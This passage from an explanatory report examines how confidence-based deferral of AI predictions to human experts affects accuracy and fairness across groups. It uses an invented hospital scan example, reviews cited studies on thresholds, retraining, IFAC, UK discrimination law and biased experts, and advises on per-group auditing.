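| C | −0.50 | 69% | 82% | 62% |

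The curves for A and B have the same shape, but the ratio of their error rates grows from 2.7 to about 6 because a small shift in the centre greatly changes how much of the curve lies below −1, where the confident errors are. For group C, deferral removes right answers faster than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetrical curves, a higher threshold improves accuracy in groups that start at 50% or better and reduces it in groups that start lower. The worst group in CelebA started below 50% accuracy.

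They also propose a benchmark, a system that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them at random without regard to group. In the running example, its error rates would be about 1.5% for A and 4.3% for B. B's actual rate of 8% is nearly twice as high, so the growth in the ratio does not come only from having fewer errors overall. The real classifiers in the study also did worse than the benchmark for the worst group. No one could run the benchmark system, because it requires the correct answers, but a hospital can calculate the benchmark's error rates from past scans with known diagnoses.

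### Equal deferral rates do not mean equal errors

Jones and colleagues show why deferring the same share of each group can be the wrong aim. If the model is more than 50% accurate on both groups before any cases are deferred, a system can match their benchmark only if, when it begins to defer cases, it defers the groups at least in proportion to their error rates. Here, that would mean deferring scans from group B about 2.7 times as often as scans from group A. If the hospital deferred 30% of each group instead, it would automate another 400 scans from B, all with low confidence scores, even though the model does worse on that group.

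*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that coverage is equal between groups at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. Without that independence, coverage may still be equal at one threshold, but this does not imply equal accuracy.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reported fairly even deferral in education. It tested models that predict students' answers to questions and withhold their least certain 20% of predictions. The share withheld was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. It was 15% to 18% for school years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for years 9 to 11, and the paper attributes the higher rates in the later years to harder mathematics questions. These rates do not show whether the remaining predictions were equally accurate for each group.

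Unequal deferral may also affect the experts who receive the cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that standard methods of learning to defer may send experts a disproportionate share of cases with rarer answers. A user study with 226 participants linked such imbalance to worse decisions on the deferred cases. The imbalance was between answers, such as "diseased" and "healthy", not between groups of people. A hospital where a third of deferred scans come from group B could still check for a similar effect.

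### Remedies and their costs

Deferral can make some kinds of fairness easier to achieve. Equalised odds, for example, requires equal rates of false positives and false negatives across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier forced to decide every case cannot always satisfy such criteria. The difficulty is choosing which cases to defer.

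The hospital could set a higher threshold for group B. Suppose the 500 automated scans from group B on which the model is least confident contain 60 of the group's 80 errors. The hospital defers those 500 scans and, to keep the experts' workload the same, automates another 500 scans from group A, on which the model makes 25 errors.

| Invented example | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
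| Group A, automated errors | 60 in 6,000 (1.0%) | 85 in 6,500 (1.3%) |
| Group B, automated errors | 80 in 1,000 (8.0%) | 20 in 500 (4.0%) |
| All automated errors | 140 | 105 |
| Share of B's scans deferred | 50% | 75% |

Separate thresholds leave 25 more unreviewed errors in group A and make many patients in group B wait longer. The total number of unreviewed errors falls because the confidence scores are less reliable for B. Near the threshold, the model is wrong on 12% of B's scans and only 5% of A's. Recalibrating B's scores separately would correct the same fault. If the scores were equally reliable for both groups, a single threshold would already minimise unreviewed errors for a given workload, and separate thresholds would reduce the gap between the groups but increase the total.

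Another remedy is to retrain the model. Jones and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Accuracy in the worst groups improved consistently as coverage fell, at a rate close to their benchmark, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training data but not for new cases, and a hospital cannot use it if it cannot alter the software it has bought.

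*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) adds unfairness as a separate reason to defer. Its system, IFAC, first searches for suspicious patterns in a model's predictions. In a hypothetical example, the model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and 40% of other people with the same degree. When a new case fits such a pattern, IFAC finds the most similar past cases inside and outside a favoured reference group and compares their outcomes. If the difference is too large, it treats the prediction as unfair.

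IFAC keeps predictions that are fair and confident. It defers those that are fair but uncertain or unfair but confident, and gives the reviewer the reasons for suspecting unfairness. Lenders and colleagues report that, among the cases IFAC does not defer, error rates and the share of favourable decisions differ less between groups. The fairness checks use protected characteristics, and the extra deferrals take up expert time.

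When a prediction is both unfair and uncertain, IFAC reverses it without human review, on the assumption that it was probably wrong. The reversed decision is still automated, so any error in it counts towards residual harm. For a scan, sending the case to an expert would be safer.

### The legal case for selective friction

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine unequal deferral under UK law. They compare two ways to handle uncertain predictions in systems where a person makes every final decision. With selective abstention, the system withholds uncertain predictions and the person decides without them. With selective friction, the system shows every prediction but adds a yellow flag to uncertain ones.

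Sargeant and colleagues use consumer credit as one of their case studies. Some groups have thinner or less accurate credit records, so a model's predictions for them are often less certain. With selective abstention, two applicants who are equally likely to repay may go through different processes. One gets a quick and fairly consistent decision made with AI, while the other waits for a loan officer to decide without it. The researchers argue that the law can recognise this difference in process as a disadvantage in its own right.

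The Equality Act 2010 prohibits two kinds of discrimination that could apply:

- **Direct discrimination** means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. With narrow exceptions, no justification is allowed. An uncertainty threshold would qualify only if it were a close proxy for the characteristic, which may be hard to prove.
- **Indirect discrimination** occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The organisation can defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

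Indirect discrimination is easier to establish, because the threshold is a neutral rule and a claimant can use statistics to show its effect. More accurate lending would probably count as a legitimate aim, but a rule is not proportionate if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that selective friction may be a less discriminatory alternative because everyone keeps access to the prediction.

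Whether friction achieves the same aim depends on how accurate the resulting decisions are, which Sargeant and colleagues say is uncertain. In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, which came closest to testing this, participants were slightly less accurate when shown both the prediction and a deferral notice than when shown the notice alone. If friction makes decisions less accurate, an organisation has a stronger argument for abstention. A loan officer might also treat a yellow flag as a mark against the applicant.

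The hospital could use friction for its 3,000 deferred scans, but half of group B's patients would still wait for an expert. Using it for every scan would end automated decisions. Separate thresholds for each group have their own legal problem if a protected characteristic defines the groups, because the hospital would be using that characteristic openly. Whether more frequent expert review counts as less favourable treatment would then depend on whether it helps or harms the patients who get it.

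### When the experts are biased

Frequent deferral protects a group only if the experts make better decisions about it than the model does. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) trained a system to combine a model with several possibly biased experts. The task was to identify offensive Twitter posts, which a dialect model had divided into two groups, posts in African-American English (AAE) and other posts.

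The experiments compared ordinary training with two fairer versions. The balanced version gives equal weight to the two dialects, African American English (AAE) and non-AAE, and the minimax version minimises the loss for whichever dialect has the higher loss. One test used 20 simulated experts, 15 of them biased against AAE posts and 5 against non-AAE posts. Another used decisions by 170 paid online workers on 1,471 posts.

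| Accuracy | Simulated experts, AAE | Simulated experts, other posts | Real workers, AAE | Real workers, other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Ordinary training | 97% | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Balanced | 98% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax | 97% | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The minimax version nearly eliminated the difference between dialects with simulated experts, but with real workers the fairer versions did no better than ordinary training. Adding people raised accuracy by 3 points on AAE posts and 11 points on other posts, which turned a small advantage for AAE posts into a small disadvantage. The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so the reversal may be due to chance.

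On average, the workers were right on 76% of AAE posts and 78% of other posts, but much of the bias among them was not visible in these averages. Individually, 92 workers did better on other posts, by 8.5 points on average, and 75 did better on AAE posts, by 7.1 points. Which worker receives a post can therefore matter more than one would expect from the averages. Identifying the right people was difficult because each had labelled only part of the data. When Keswani and colleagues limited the number of workers consulted, the system needed about 60 per post to match or beat the model alone, more than most organisations could ask about one case.

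Madras and colleagues studied bias in a single decision-maker. The protected characteristic was race in their data on reoffending and age in their data on patients' health. They added a term to the learning-to-defer objective that penalized differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. When the decision-maker was strongly biased, the system deferred less overall and at different rates for the two groups, which partly offset the bias. When they made the decision-maker unreliable on younger defendants or male patients, the system deferred fewer of those cases.

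In the test with unreliable decision-makers, each dataset had four subgroups, and the deferring systems with the highest overall accuracy also had the highest accuracy for whichever subgroup did worst. But the decision-makers were classifiers with known faults, so the results show what a system can do when it has good data on an expert's bias.

These results make it harder to set a rule about deferral rates. If experts misread group B's scans more often than the model does, the hospital should defer fewer of them, as with the blurred scans earlier, even though this increases B's automated errors. Better still, the hospital could find experts who read those scans well. An operator that looks only at deferral rates could mistake a drop in deferrals for an improvement in the model.

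### What to report for each group

For each group, a hospital should report the six figures recommended earlier for the whole service, from coverage to the error rate of experts alone. It should add the number of scans, the waiting times for deferred scans, and separate counts of missed diseases and false alarms.

The reference diagnoses must be equally reliable for each group. If doctors miss a disease more often in group B, some of the model's errors there will look like correct decisions. Testing group A more often could have a similar effect by revealing errors that would stay hidden in B.

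Small samples are the main obstacle. A random audit of 300 automated scans would include only about 43 from group B. If the model misread 3 of them, the estimated error rate would be 7%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 19%. Even if the audit found no errors in group B, the true rate could still be as high as 6.7% by a one-sided 95% bound.

Auditing 150 scans from each group would help. Twelve errors among B's 150 would give an interval of about 4% to 14%. As with the earlier stratified audit, the hospital would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

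Dividing patients into finer groups quickly leaves too few scans in each. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so an audit of 300 scans would average 7.5 per combination. But reporting only broad groups can leave disparities between smaller subgroups unaddressed, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* points out. The hospital should choose a few groups in advance, based on who is likely to be badly served, and pool audits over several years or with other hospitals that use the same software.

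Testing many groups produces false alarms, as frequent monitoring does. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two of the 40 combinations would appear to differ even if all had the same error rate. The hospital should test any difference between groups directly, as with the chest X-ray results for men and women from Palomba and colleagues. It should also publish the number of scans and errors behind each rate so that others can combine them with their own counts.
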